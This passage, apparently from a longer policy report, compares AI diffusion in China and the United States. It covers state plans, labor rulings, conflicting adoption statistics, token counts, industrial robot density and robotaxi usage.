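Some people close to the government are fairly cautious about deploying AI. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council research center, told China Daily that the main obstacles in manufacturing lie outside the models. Factories have strict requirements for data and reliability, every production line is different, and projects cost too much to repeat at scale. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economics institute, warned in the Xinhua article against adopting AI in education, health care and public administration just because others are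 doing so. Both problems resemble those Ding describes. Officials had installed a great deal of AI by late 2026, but it was still difficult to make it useful in an ordinary workshop.

### Whether China chose deployment or had to settle for it

If China emphasizes deployment only because it lacks the chips to compete at the frontier, AI Plus is poor evidence that Chinese leaders agree with Ding. They might abandon the strategy once they have enough chips.

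This explanation has some support. AI Plus appeared 17 months after the American chip controls of October 2022, and the United States Studies Centre calls access to the most advanced chips a key vulnerability for China. A government that expects a chip shortage has good reason to favor small, cheap models and the factories it already has.

China's interest in AI applications predates the US export controls on chips. Its 2017 national AI plan led local governments to build research parks and subsidize AI companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly in terms of specific uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation. The controls also had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

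Scarce chips are also an odd reason to choose deployment, since running models for hundreds of millions of people takes computing power too. Beijing has added to the scarcity, in part by telling large companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy Nvidia's chips, as the United States Studies Centre reports. Chen says Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose from less than 10 percent before the controls to nearly 50 percent three years later.

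Economic need probably explains China's push to deploy AI more than limited access to chips does. Even with unlimited chips, China would have reasons to want AI in its factories. Its working-age population is shrinking, its consumers spend little, and its property crisis has lasted years. Scanlon writes that Chinese officials see rapid diffusion as essential to growth under these conditions. China also has an enormous manufacturing sector that can use AI, while the American economy depends more on services.

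China is also pursuing frontier AI. In the same Opinions that set the 70 percent target, the State Council backs research into new model designs, breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The manufacturing plan includes high-end chips for training models and laboratories for brain-inspired AI. A draft of the Five-Year Plan promised to explore paths to artificial general intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have also led some of the largest financing rounds in Chinese AI.

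A single line about AGI in a long plan is weak evidence that China is racing to build it, because Chinese plans mention many technologies. China's funding for chips and model developers is better evidence. China seems to have put deployment first mainly for economic reasons and partly because of the chip controls, but it also funds frontier research. Chen sees no contradiction, because he expects progress in models and deployment to reinforce each other.

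### Workers, courts and the fear of unrest

Beijing wants companies to adopt AI quickly but doesn't want them to fire people, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment (*Fired over AI, vindicated by court*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*).

Three rulings show how judges and arbitrators have handled it.

- **Beijing:** A company laid off a whole department of map data collectors and replaced it with AI. An arbitration panel ruled for one of the workers because the company had adopted AI voluntarily, to stay competitive.
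- **Hangzhou:** An AI company replaced a quality supervisor, whom the court called Zhou, and offered him a job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. He refused and the company fired him. The court found the dismissal unlawful, and the authorities made the case a model for others.
- **Guangzhou:** A technology company dismissed a graphic designer named Wei after AI took over his work, and paid him 41,000 yuan. The court ordered it to pay another 35,000 yuan, or about $5,200.

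The legal question is whether AI changes a company's circumstances so much that it can no longer keep the worker. The Guangzhou company had cited "major changes in objective circumstances". The Hangzhou judges found that the employer was not downsizing or in difficulty, and that nothing prevented it from continuing the contract, according to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Before dismissing a worker, employers have to offer retraining or a reasonable alternative job.

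These rulings make replacing people slower and more expensive, but probably not by much. An extra $5,200 won't deter a company that expects to save a designer's salary every year. Eli Friedman, a labor scholar at Cornell University, also told NPR that he doubts the state will enforce its labor laws rigorously (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026). The rulings don't stop a company from adopting AI and hiring fewer people next year, which would especially hurt graduates.

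Public anger has had more direct effects. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Baidu's robotaxis, and the dispute spread across social media. Scanlon writes that for several months afterwards, the authorities froze approvals for new Baidu vehicles and the company's expansion to other cities. An industry representative told her that the delivery company Meituan had limited its driverless vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. She concludes that China's political system may be less capable of disruptive diffusion than many people in Washington assume.

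Chen is less sure that workers can make themselves heard. The leading AI cities depend on migrants who lack a local *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to public services, and local officials have no formal political responsibility for them. When he and Rithmire spoke to local officials, hardly any of them mentioned job losses. Scanlon and Chen may both be right about different workers, since taxi drivers who fill a city's streets are hard to ignore, while a migrant who loses a warehouse job may go home.

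China's central government has begun to address AI's effect on jobs. In June 2026 it ordered research into a system to monitor how AI creates and destroys jobs, as The Next Web reported in *China's new five-year plan*. In October the State Council's general office issued guidelines on AI and employment. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), officials should introduce AI first where work is dangerous or workers are scarce, and manage its "scope, pace, and intensity" in labor-intensive industries. The guidelines also encourage companies to warn workers before deploying AI on a large scale.

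A few weeks later, the NDRC named mining, work at heights and disaster response as its next priorities. All three fit the guidelines, since few people will protest if robots take over coal mine inspections. But most jobs are less dangerous, and much of AI's economic value could come from doing office work with fewer people.

The 70 percent target is loose enough that a province could make progress toward it without replacing any workers. It counts devices and agents, so AI phones and connected cars would qualify. A strict productivity target would have forced a harder choice between meeting the target and protecting jobs.

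### Waste and overcapacity

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that AI Plus could also fail because local governments are short of cash and venture capital may be too scarce. If every city backs its own AI companies, they may duplicate one another's work and compete until nobody makes a profit, a pattern the Chinese call *involution*.

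State money helped Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars dominate the world market, but they built far more factories than they needed, prices collapsed and other countries raised trade barriers. Chen sees the same competition beginning in humanoid robots, where at least five companies are racing to expand and several have already made more than 1,000 machines. He expects any correction to come as a political signal from Beijing, because the companies and cities involved don't respond to falling prices as private investors would.

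A glut can help diffusion even though investors lose money, because a small manufacturer may get a robot for half the price it would otherwise have paid. The greater danger is that cities spend their limited funds on producing AI and have little left to help anyone use it. Subsidies may also miss the places that most need them. Chen names eight cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, that together hold the overwhelming majority of China's AI firms and investment. All eight are far from the small firms in Qinghai that Ding uses as his test of real diffusion.

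### What the United States has done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a title about winning a race, but its diagnosis is close to Ding's. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations, as a bottleneck for AI. It gives health care as an example of a field where distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards hold the technology back. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry and proposes standards for particular industries, more training for workers, and places where companies could test AI under lighter rules. China's State Council similarly wants local authorities to tolerate some trial and error.

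The American plan has no counterpart to the 70 percent target, and Washington has fewer ways to pursue one. For example, it can't require a private steelmaker to be the first customer for a robot. Jernite and colleagues describe American industrial strategy as working through a few large companies, which the government supports with contracts, grants and exemptions from rules.

Federal agencies can adopt AI themselves. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced deals in which OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for a dollar. The deals were a quick way to give many officials access, but they also made those officials dependent on very few suppliers. Jernite and colleagues point to contract disputes and national security designations involving the two companies in 2026 as evidence that trouble with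 one or two providers can spread widely.

In the same month, the Labor Department encouraged states to spend existing workforce funds on training in AI skills. The National Science Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation backed a two-day workshop where about 100 experts reviewed the country's existing resources for spreading AI. SeedAI's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* lists libraries, community colleges, small business centers and the Cooperative Extension System, through which universities have long taught new methods to farmers. The experts thought these institutions could spread AI across the country but lacked the staff, training and steady funding to do it.

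This is an American version of Ding's skill infrastructure, and some of it descends directly from the land-grant universities in his history of machine tools. Community colleges have already begun teaching applied AI. *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an exercise at Miami Dade College in which a student has a language model draft a reply to a customer, checks the draft for accuracy and privacy, and records what the model got wrong. Such a course may produce people who can get a Miami insurance office to use a frontier model sensibly, though it won't produce people who can build one.

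CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* suggests finding more of these people among young Americans, who could help organizations adopt AI. Unemployment has risen in this group, and many of its members are comfortable with new software. The paper treats the administration's higher education reforms as an opportunity, while acknowledging criticism of the government's actions against universities. That conflict helps explain Ding's low opinion of the administration's record.

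Culbreth (2026) argues in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that much of the American discussion of diffusion is about chip controls and whether allies buy American AI, and that domestic use gets too little attention.

Ding tries to change that in a September 2025 paper for RAND, most of which covers how the United States should carry out a national diffusion strategy. Chen recommends retraining workers, using government purchasing to bring AI into factories and public services, supporting robotics companies, and forming partnerships with allies that manufacture. He advises against copying China's investor-state, because the United States lacks the institutions that make it work.

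Several of Chen's proposals would steer AI toward particular industries, especially manufacturing. Ding's theory suggests spending more of the money on general skills, which are useful whichever industries benefit most from AI.

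## How many people and firms use AI in each country

Published estimates of AI use in China in the first half of 2026 range from 16 percent of working-age people to more than half of the whole population. Estimates for firms vary just as much. A comparison that takes the American rate from one source and the Chinese rate from another can therefore put either country ahead, depending on the sources chosen.

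### Two counts of people

Microsoft estimates AI use in 147 economies using a single method, so its figures are the usual starting point for comparing countries. In November 2025, it estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age people (15 to 64) in the United States and 15.4 percent in China used generative AI. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body that surveys internet use in China, reports much higher numbers for the country.

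| Period | United States, Microsoft | China, Microsoft | China, CNNIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | 36.5% (515 million) |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% | 42.8% (602 million) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | – | Over 50% (over 700 million) |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives both countries' rates for 2025, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the American rate for the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese rate for that quarter comes from an AFP report in Arab News, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The latest American rate comes from ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). CNNIC's counts appear in Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) and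 Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

The United States ranked 21st in the world in AI adoption in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24th at the end of 2025. Microsoft concludes that leading in innovation and infrastructure doesn't by itself produce broad adoption. Ding makes the same distinction between innovation capacity and diffusion capacity.

The two sources also show different trends in China. Microsoft's rate for China rose by one percentage point between early 2025 and early 2026. CNNIC's count was 249 million at the end of 2024 and had almost tripled by the middle of 2026.

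### How Microsoft makes its estimate

Microsoft can see which websites people visit on Windows computers if they have agreed to share the data, but it doesn't have this data for most phones. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate AI use on both. They multiply the share of Microsoft's users who visit AI sites by the share of people who have a computer, then scale the result up for phones using the ratio of phone to computer traffic on the web as a whole.

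As a made-up example, suppose 20 percent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and 40 percent of its people have a computer. Then 8 percent of people use AI on a computer. If phones carry one and a half times as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that 12 percent use AI on a phone. It subtracts 1 percentage point for people who do both and estimates that 19 percent of people use AI.

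An error in the first number carries through to the final one. If the Windows data missed some popular chatbots and the true share of users was 30 percent, the final number should have been about 28 percent.

This is a serious problem in China. CNNIC found that 99.6 percent of Chinese internet users go online by phone, while only about a third use a desktop and about a third a laptop. Microsoft therefore has to infer most Chinese use from a minority of devices. The list of AI services that Misra and colleagues tracked includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Qwen, but leaves out Doubao, ByteDance's popular chatbot, and Moonshot's Kimi. Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the Chinese market in 2025 is hard to interpret if the company wasn't counting some of DeepSeek's main rivals.

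Microsoft's estimates are also harder to interpret for countries where fewer Windows users than average agree to share their data, because Microsoft blends its measurements for those countries with the world average. If a country's consent rate is half the average, half of its estimate is the global figure. In the second half of 2025, the estimated rate of AI use was 16.3 percent both in China and worldwide. This may be a coincidence, and China is large enough to pull the world average toward its own rate, but heavy blending would produce the same result.

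Misra and colleagues warn that their data for China are limited. Their 15.4 percent figure is an average over a period that began in late 2024. They also report a rarely cited three-month average, which rose from 8 percent to 20 percent after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. A rate of 20 percent would mean more than 195 million users. Microsoft's later figure of 16.3 percent is lower than that peak, so either some of the new users left or the company calculated the two numbers differently.

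### Why CNNIC's numbers are higher

CNNIC bases its figures on surveys of the public. Its internet statistics cover everyone aged six and over, and it divides the number of AI users by the whole population. Microsoft counts only people aged 15 to 64. Many Chinese schoolchildren use AI for homework, so some of the difference must come from the age ranges used.

Age can't explain most of the gap between CNNIC's and Microsoft's figures, though. CNNIC counted 602 million AI users in December 2025, including 30.9 million aged 60 or over. Its age breakdown implies about 204 million internet users under 20. Even if all of them used AI, subtracting both groups would leave about 367 million people. That is 38 percent of China's working-age population, more than twice Microsoft's estimate for the same months.

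The rest of the gap must come from how each organization defines and measures AI use. A person who once asked a phone assistant to explain a medical form might tell a surveyor that she uses AI, but she would not appear in Microsoft's Windows data. Survey respondents can also misremember, or say yes because AI is fashionable. Another reason for caution is that CNNIC belongs to a state that wants high adoption, although its figures for other services have long been a standard source on the Chinese internet.

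American surveys also show higher rates of AI use than Microsoft does. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who regularly survey Americans about generative AI, found that about 55 percent of people aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2025. That is about twice Microsoft's estimate for the United States that year.

Comparing surveys with surveys is fairer. If CNNIC's count is right, between 38 and 62 percent of working-age Chinese people were using generative AI in December 2025. The lower figure leaves out everyone under 20 or over 59, and the higher one assumes that every user was of working age. The American rate a few months earlier falls inside that range. The United States was probably still ahead in 2025, since some of CNNIC's users are certainly children, but its lead may have been small. By mid-2026, China's count had grown by about 100 million.

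Microsoft's data are better for comparing the United States with other rich countries, where more people use Windows and Microsoft tracks the main chatbots. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a country's income per person and its rate of AI use, and the United States fell below the trend. China's rate of 15.4 percent was close to those of Brazil and Mexico, which have roughly similar incomes. Even if Microsoft's figures for both countries are right, wealth could account for much of the American lead, so the lead would be weak evidence that the United States is unusually good at spreading technology.

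### Rate and headcount

China has more than four times as many working-age people as the United States, so it can have more AI users even if a smaller share of them use AI. CSIS calculates this from Microsoft's first figures.

| | Working-age population (implied) | Rate | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220 million | 26.3% | 57.9 million |
| China | 977 million | 15.4% | 150.4 million |

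The share of people who use AI is 11 percentage points higher in the United States, but China has 2.6 times as many users. Applied to the same populations, Microsoft's rates for the first quarter of 2026 give 69 million users in the United States and 160 million in China, a ratio of 2.3 to one in China's favor. The United States would have more users only if its rate were more than 4.4 times China's, which could happen only if AI use in China were very low.

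The usage rate is the relevant measure for Ding's argument, which depends on productivity, or output per worker. If each AI user produced 10 percent more than before and users were otherwise average workers, output per worker would rise by 2.6 percent in the United States and 1.5 percent in China. China has far more users, but more than four-fifths of its workers would produce no more than before.

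Headcount is useful for other questions, because a Chinese company with 150 million potential customers can spread the cost of building a model over more people and collect more data. But a count of users mostly reflects China's population, which was an advantage long before AI. By the same arithmetic India, at 14.2 percent, would have far more users than the United States, and few people conclude that India is ahead in AI diffusion.

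The rate for individuals is only a rough guide to what Ding cares about, because a teenager who makes pictures with a chatbot raises it as much as an engineer who uses one to redesign a pump. Figures for firms fit his theory better.

### Official figures for firms

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses of all sizes and collects answers every two weeks. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Roughly one in ten said yes. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the rate rose to about 17 or 18 percent by the end of the year.

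Much of that jump came from the new wording. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its job advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series would give the false impression that American firms had adopted AI at extraordinary speed in a few weeks. The newer question is probably the better measure of diffusion, since a general-purpose technology should be useful in accounting and marketing as well as in production.

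The bureau's headline rate also gives every firm the same weight regardless of size, so it mostly reflects tiny firms, which are the majority. If an economy has 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 500, and 9 of the small firms and 6 of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 15 percent of firms, but those firms employ 56 percent of all workers. The share of firms is better for judging whether AI has reached small businesses, and the share of workers is better for judging how much of the economy it could affect. The share of workers still doesn't show how many of them use AI themselves, because a firm of 500 counts as an adopter even if only its lawyers use it.

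China's official figure covers manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million. More than 30 percent of these manufacturers used AI by June 2026, according to CCTV News' *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), which reports on CNNIC's latest study. Officials had already put the rate at just over 30 percent at the end of 2025, so adoption may have slowed in the first half of 2026, or officials may have repeated a round number.

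China's 30 percent and America's 18 percent are not comparable enough to show that Chinese firms are ahead. The Chinese figure leaves out small workshops, shops, restaurants and offices, while the American one includes firms of every size in nearly every industry. Larger firms generally adopt AI sooner, so the American rate would almost certainly rise if the Census Bureau dropped every business with revenue under $3 million. The Chinese figure may also include older kinds of AI, such as cameras that detect defects.

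For Ding's purposes, the Chinese figure leaves out the firms that matter most, the small businesses far from the leading cities.

### What the consultants' surveys measured

Two of the contradictory surveys that CSIS cites are commercial ones from 2024. They differ partly because they asked different people about different things.

In the first, McKinsey puts AI use at 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. CSIS describes these as shares of organizations, but they match a chart in McKinsey's *The state of AI* about respondents' own use of generative AI. In Greater China, 25 percent of respondents regularly used it only for work and 31 percent used it both for work and outside it. In North America, the shares were 15 and 42 percent. The totals therefore measure how many respondents regularly used generative AI at work, not how many firms had adopted it.

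McKinsey's respondents were more senior than typical workers. About 80 percent of the 1,491 respondents worldwide were managers or executives, and more than a third held the most senior positions. Executives were also more likely than midlevel managers to use generative AI regularly at work (53 percent versus 44 percent). The regional samples were small, with 355 people in North America and 200 in Greater China, which in McKinsey's definition includes Hong Kong and Taiwan. Even with random samples of that size, chance alone could shift the difference between the regions by eight or nine points, so a one-point gap isn't evidence that either side leads or strong evidence that they are tied.

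The other survey, by the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes, put China well ahead in using generative AI. Among 1,600 decision-makers in many countries, 83 percent of those in China said their organizations were using the technology by mid-2024, compared with 65 percent in the United States. An organization where one department was testing a chatbot would have counted as using it. But 24 percent of American respondents reported that their organizations had fully implemented generative AI, compared with 19 percent in China.

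Both samples probably overstate adoption, because people who work with technology budgets or choose to answer a questionnaire about AI tend to work for companies that use it. In July 2024, 78 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one business function, while the Census Bureau's rate was below 10 percent. The bureau's narrower question explains some of this difference, and its inclusion of ordinary small firms explains a lot of it.

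For its much more recent report, *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said that their organizations regularly used AI in at least one function. An adoption rate that high is almost uninformative, since it can hardly rise any further. The headline results also combine all the countries, so they don't show which one leads.

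This evidence doesn't clearly show whether Chinese or American firms use AI more. A good comparison would use the same survey question with random samples of firms in both countries and report results for small and large firms separately.

### How much people use it

As adoption rates rise, intensity of use becomes the more important difference between countries, but the evidence on it is even patchier than the evidence on adoption.

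CNNIC reports that people in China spent 510 million more hours in generative AI apps in December 2025 than in December 2024, an increase of 176.7 percent. That implies a total of about 800 million hours in December 2025, or about 80 minutes for each of the 602 million users, which is less than three minutes a day. Users of short-video apps spent about 71 hours each in those apps that month.

These figures suggest that many of China's hundreds of millions of users are light ones. However, they cover phone apps, so they would miss AI use on office computers and inside other apps. Time spent may also be a poor measure of how much people get from AI, since a two-minute instruction to an agent can produce an afternoon's work.

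**Purposes.** In CNNIC's 2026 study, 76 percent of Chinese users used AI to answer questions, 47.8 percent for pictures or video, 37.6 percent for text, and 32.5 percent for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. If there are 700 million users, that last share is almost 230 million people, which is more than Microsoft's estimate of *all* Chinese users. CCTV News also reports that people used AI office apps more than twice as often as a year earlier.

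Bick and his coauthors estimated that Americans used generative AI in 5.7 percent of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. That averages a little more than two hours per worker in a 40-hour week, including the many workers who never use it. This measure comes closest of those here to what Ding's theory requires, because it combines how many people use AI with how much of their working time they use it for. It doesn't show whether they did the work better.

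There is no equally good figure for China. American AI companies publish detailed studies of the tasks people use their models for, but these can't provide one because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

Some analysts compare how many tokens models process. China's National Data Administration reported that the country's daily total had passed 30 trillion by the end of June 2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. Google reported that its products and services were processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month that summer, or about 32 trillion a day.

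One American company was thus handling about as many tokens as all of China. But Google's users live all over the world, and its total includes the AI summaries shown above search results, whether or not users want them. Token counts also measure the computing used as much as the benefit gained. A model that reasons at length may use thousands of tokens on a question that another model answers in fifty, so a country could double its total by switching to wordier models. Firms that run open-weight models on their own computers may not be counted in any total.

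China's daily token total also shows little about where in the economy people use AI. In 2026, the 34 newest flagship factories together used about a hundred-thousandth as many tokens per day as the whole country had a year earlier. Chatbots, search and software development probably account for far more of the total than factories do. CCTV News adds that Chinese teams built the top six models on a global ranking of model use, but such rankings show whose models developers choose, and many of those developers live outside China.

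**Paid use.** A subscription is a good sign that somebody finds AI valuable. The United States has the most paying ChatGPT subscribers, according to Microsoft's account of South Korea, which ranks second. This measure understates AI use in China, where ChatGPT isn't available and even heavy users of DeepSeek's chatbot pay nothing. It also counts Americans who no longer use ChatGPT but forgot to cancel their subscriptions.

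Spending by firms has the same weakness. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 said operating costs had limited their organizations' use of AI. Chinese models are often cheaper to run, so a Chinese firm could spend less than an American one and still use AI more.

**Agents.** A firm that relies on agents is probably using AI intensively. In the same survey, 40 percent of respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents in at least one function, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. The diffusion school would expect this pattern, with large firms moving ahead while small ones struggle to follow, but these figures are for the world as a whole.

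Nobody has published a figure for AI agents that would allow a fair comparison of the United States and China. Microsoft reports that agents contributed to 83,000 accepted code changes in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. These totals are global and leave out code that companies keep on their own systems. Chinese officials' counts cover only particular factories.

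There is stronger evidence of intensive AI use at work in the United States than in China, but this is partly because researchers in the United States have looked for it. The table below shows a lead only where the same organization measured both countries in the same way.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft) | November 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | United States, though the Chinese figure is unreliable |
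| The same | First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | United States, with the same doubt |
| Number of working-age users (CSIS, from Microsoft's rates) | November 2025 | 57.9 million | 150.4 million | China |
| People who use AI, from national surveys | August 2025 (US), December 2025 (China) | About 55% of ages 18 to 64 | 42.8% of the whole population | Unclear, because the age ranges differ |
| Firms that use AI, official figures | End of 2025 (US), June 2026 (China) | About 17 or 18% of firms of all sizes | Over 30% of larger manufacturers | Unclear, because the firms differ |
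| Survey respondents who regularly use generative AI at work (McKinsey) | July 2024 | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | Neither |
| Organizations using generative AI (SAS) | Mid-2024 | 65% | 83% | China |
| Organizations that have fully implemented it (SAS) | Mid-2024 | 24% | 19% | United States |
| Tokens processed per day | Mid-2025 | About 32 trillion by Google alone, worldwide | Over 30 trillion | Unclear |
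| Share of working hours that involve generative AI | August 2025 | 5.7% | No equivalent figure | Unknown |

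## AI in factories and its effect on productivity

Ding's theory is about growth, so even a perfect count of AI users couldn't confirm it. A country might use AI in every office without producing more. People who think China benefits more from AI usually point to its factories, which have more robots than any other country's.

### What each country's AI companies make

Most claims about AI in Chinese industry rest on government plans and a few famous companies. RAND collected better data for *AI Development in the United States and China*, a study of 743 American and 438 Chinese companies that develop AI. RAND released the study on August 17, 2026, according to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026).

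Liu (2026), in *美智库*, explains how RAND identified AI companies. RAND gathered 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and rankings of AI companies. It kept profit-making firms that build their own AI and excluded those that only install other companies' systems or supply computing power. AI search agents then classified each firm by its products and the industries it serves. People checked a random sample of 25 firms, and RAND discarded the categories on which they often disagreed with the agents.

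About 19 percent of the firms in each country build foundation models, the large general models that others can adapt. The countries differ much more in what their firms make and whom they serve, according to figures from Liu and Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026). The firm counts below are the percentages multiplied by each country's total, and one firm can appear in several rows.

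| Product or field | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% (453 firms) | 26% (114) |
| Health care and life sciences | 28% (208) | 17% (74) |
| Manufacturing | 15% (111) | 30% (131) |
| Transport | 15% (111) | 26% (114) |
| Energy | 6% (45) | 12% (53) |
| Ground robots, including four-legged ones | 16% (119) | 24% (105) |
| Autonomous driving | 7% (52) | 14% (61) |
| Humanoid robots | 2% (15) | 12% (53) |

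Chinese developers are about twice as likely as American ones to work on manufacturing or energy. But the dataset includes fewer Chinese developers, so the two countries have similar numbers in most physical industries. China has a large lead only in humanoid robots. The American developers look less industrial mainly because so many of them are software or medical companies.

The true Chinese numbers are probably higher, because RAND relied mostly on English-language sources and much Chinese AI development takes place inside power companies, banks and telecom operators that publish little about it. The company information also dates from January and February 2026, and a count of firms gives a ten-person startup the same weight as the carmaker BYD.

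RAND counted firms that develop industrial AI, so a factory that buys a camera system to find scratches isn't in the data. A country could have hundreds of these developers but few customers for them. The best hint about use is who owns the developers. In China, 56.6 percent belong to a larger group with several lines of business, compared with 28.8 percent in the United States. A carmaker's own AI team can try its work in the company's factory and has a boss who wants it to succeed, which should make adoption easier. About 16 percent of the Chinese firms, and 10 percent of the American ones, make AI mainly for their own group.

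### Robots in total and per worker

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. In 2024, China had a record 2,027,200 in operation, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), while the United States had 393,700. In 2025, Chinese factories installed another 354,000, or 59 percent of the world's new robots, and American factories installed almost 38,500, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

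China's lead in robots disappears when they are counted per worker. The Robot Report, a trade publication, puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 employees, compared with 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan. It ranks the United States eighth in the world, ahead of China.

This contradicts Klaassen and McDonald, who wrote that China had overtaken Germany and Japan. They put China's manufacturing workforce at about 105 million and America's at 13 million. With the 2024 robot stocks, those figures give about 190 robots per 10,000 workers in China and 300 in the United States. China would need fewer than about 45 million manufacturing workers for its two million robots to exceed Germany's rate. Klaassen and McDonald probably relied on an older ranking that counted only some of China's manufacturing workers. Ding's description of Chinese businesses as slow to adopt robots is therefore less out of date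 than their claim made it seem.

China is catching up, though slowly by this measure. Its installations in 2025 came to about 34 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with about 30 in the United States. China's installations also grew faster that year, by 20 percent compared with 12 percent.

Which industries buy the robots also matters, because a general-purpose technology should reach most industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 96,400 robots in electronics, 78,900 in car manufacturing, and 78,700 in metal and machinery in 2025, which together made up 72 percent of the total. Installations in metal and machinery rose by 44 percent in a year, so robots may be starting to spread beyond electronics and car plants.

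### Whether an industrial robot counts as AI

A conventional robot arm repeats a movement that an engineer has programmed, such as welding the same seam on every car door. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts the arm whether or not it uses AI. A measure of AI diffusion could count only machines that need a trained model to do their job. That would exclude the welding arm but include a robot that uses a camera to pick jumbled parts out of a bin.

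By that test, the two million robots in Chinese factories are very weak evidence of how far AI has spread there, though they might be a precondition for its spread. A plant with robots already has technicians, sensors and digital controls, and its managers are used to changing the production line to suit a machine. It may be able to add AI to some of its robots without buying new ones.

But AI can also come before robots. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers and found that using AI led plants to invest more in industrial robots. IFR also expects AI to increase demand for robots, since AI and better cameras make them easier to program and useful to new kinds of customers. A workshop might buy its first robot because AI has made it simple enough to run.

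Conventional robots are better evidence of diffusion capacity than of AI diffusion. China put this older technology into a great many factories with help from a roughly ten-year-old national strategy, and some of the same skills and institutions should help with AI. Low prices also helped. ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026) repeats an estimate that many Chinese robots are 80 percent as good as the best foreign ones and much cheaper, which makes them a good bargain for small firms.

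A robot installed in a Chinese factory counts as diffusion in China even if a foreign company made it, and foreign companies supplied 45 percent of the robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* describes China as a secondary producer of traditional robots but more competitive in cheap, flexible models that depend more on software. It treats this as a useful guide to the future market for robots with AI built in.

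### Driverless taxis and humanoid robots

In *Physical AI*, VerWey (2026) uses the title term for technologies that include robots and self-driving cars. Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI diffusion among them, because the car can't move safely without its AI models and each paid ride replaces a driver's work.

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. Baidu reported the same number of fully driverless rides a week about six months later, at the end of October. China has four times as many people as the United States, so Baidu's rides came to one a week for every 5,600 people in China, compared with one for every 1,360 people in the United States for Waymo. These figures are more than a year old and leave out smaller operators, but they suggest that China had no lead in driverless taxis in 2025, even though it had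 more developers of autonomous driving in RAND's data.

Driverless taxis also fit Ding's theory badly. Passengers need no training, and the operator can add a city without help from local engineers. The spread of these taxis depends more on the cost of the cars and on official permission, as Baidu found after the protests in Wuhan.

Chinese companies dominate most in humanoid robots. They made over 97 percent of the roughly 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *China Humanoid Makers Hold 97% of Global Shipments, Report Says*. AgiBot shipped 8,400 and Unitree 5,900. The whole industry shipped 5,100 in the first half of 2025.

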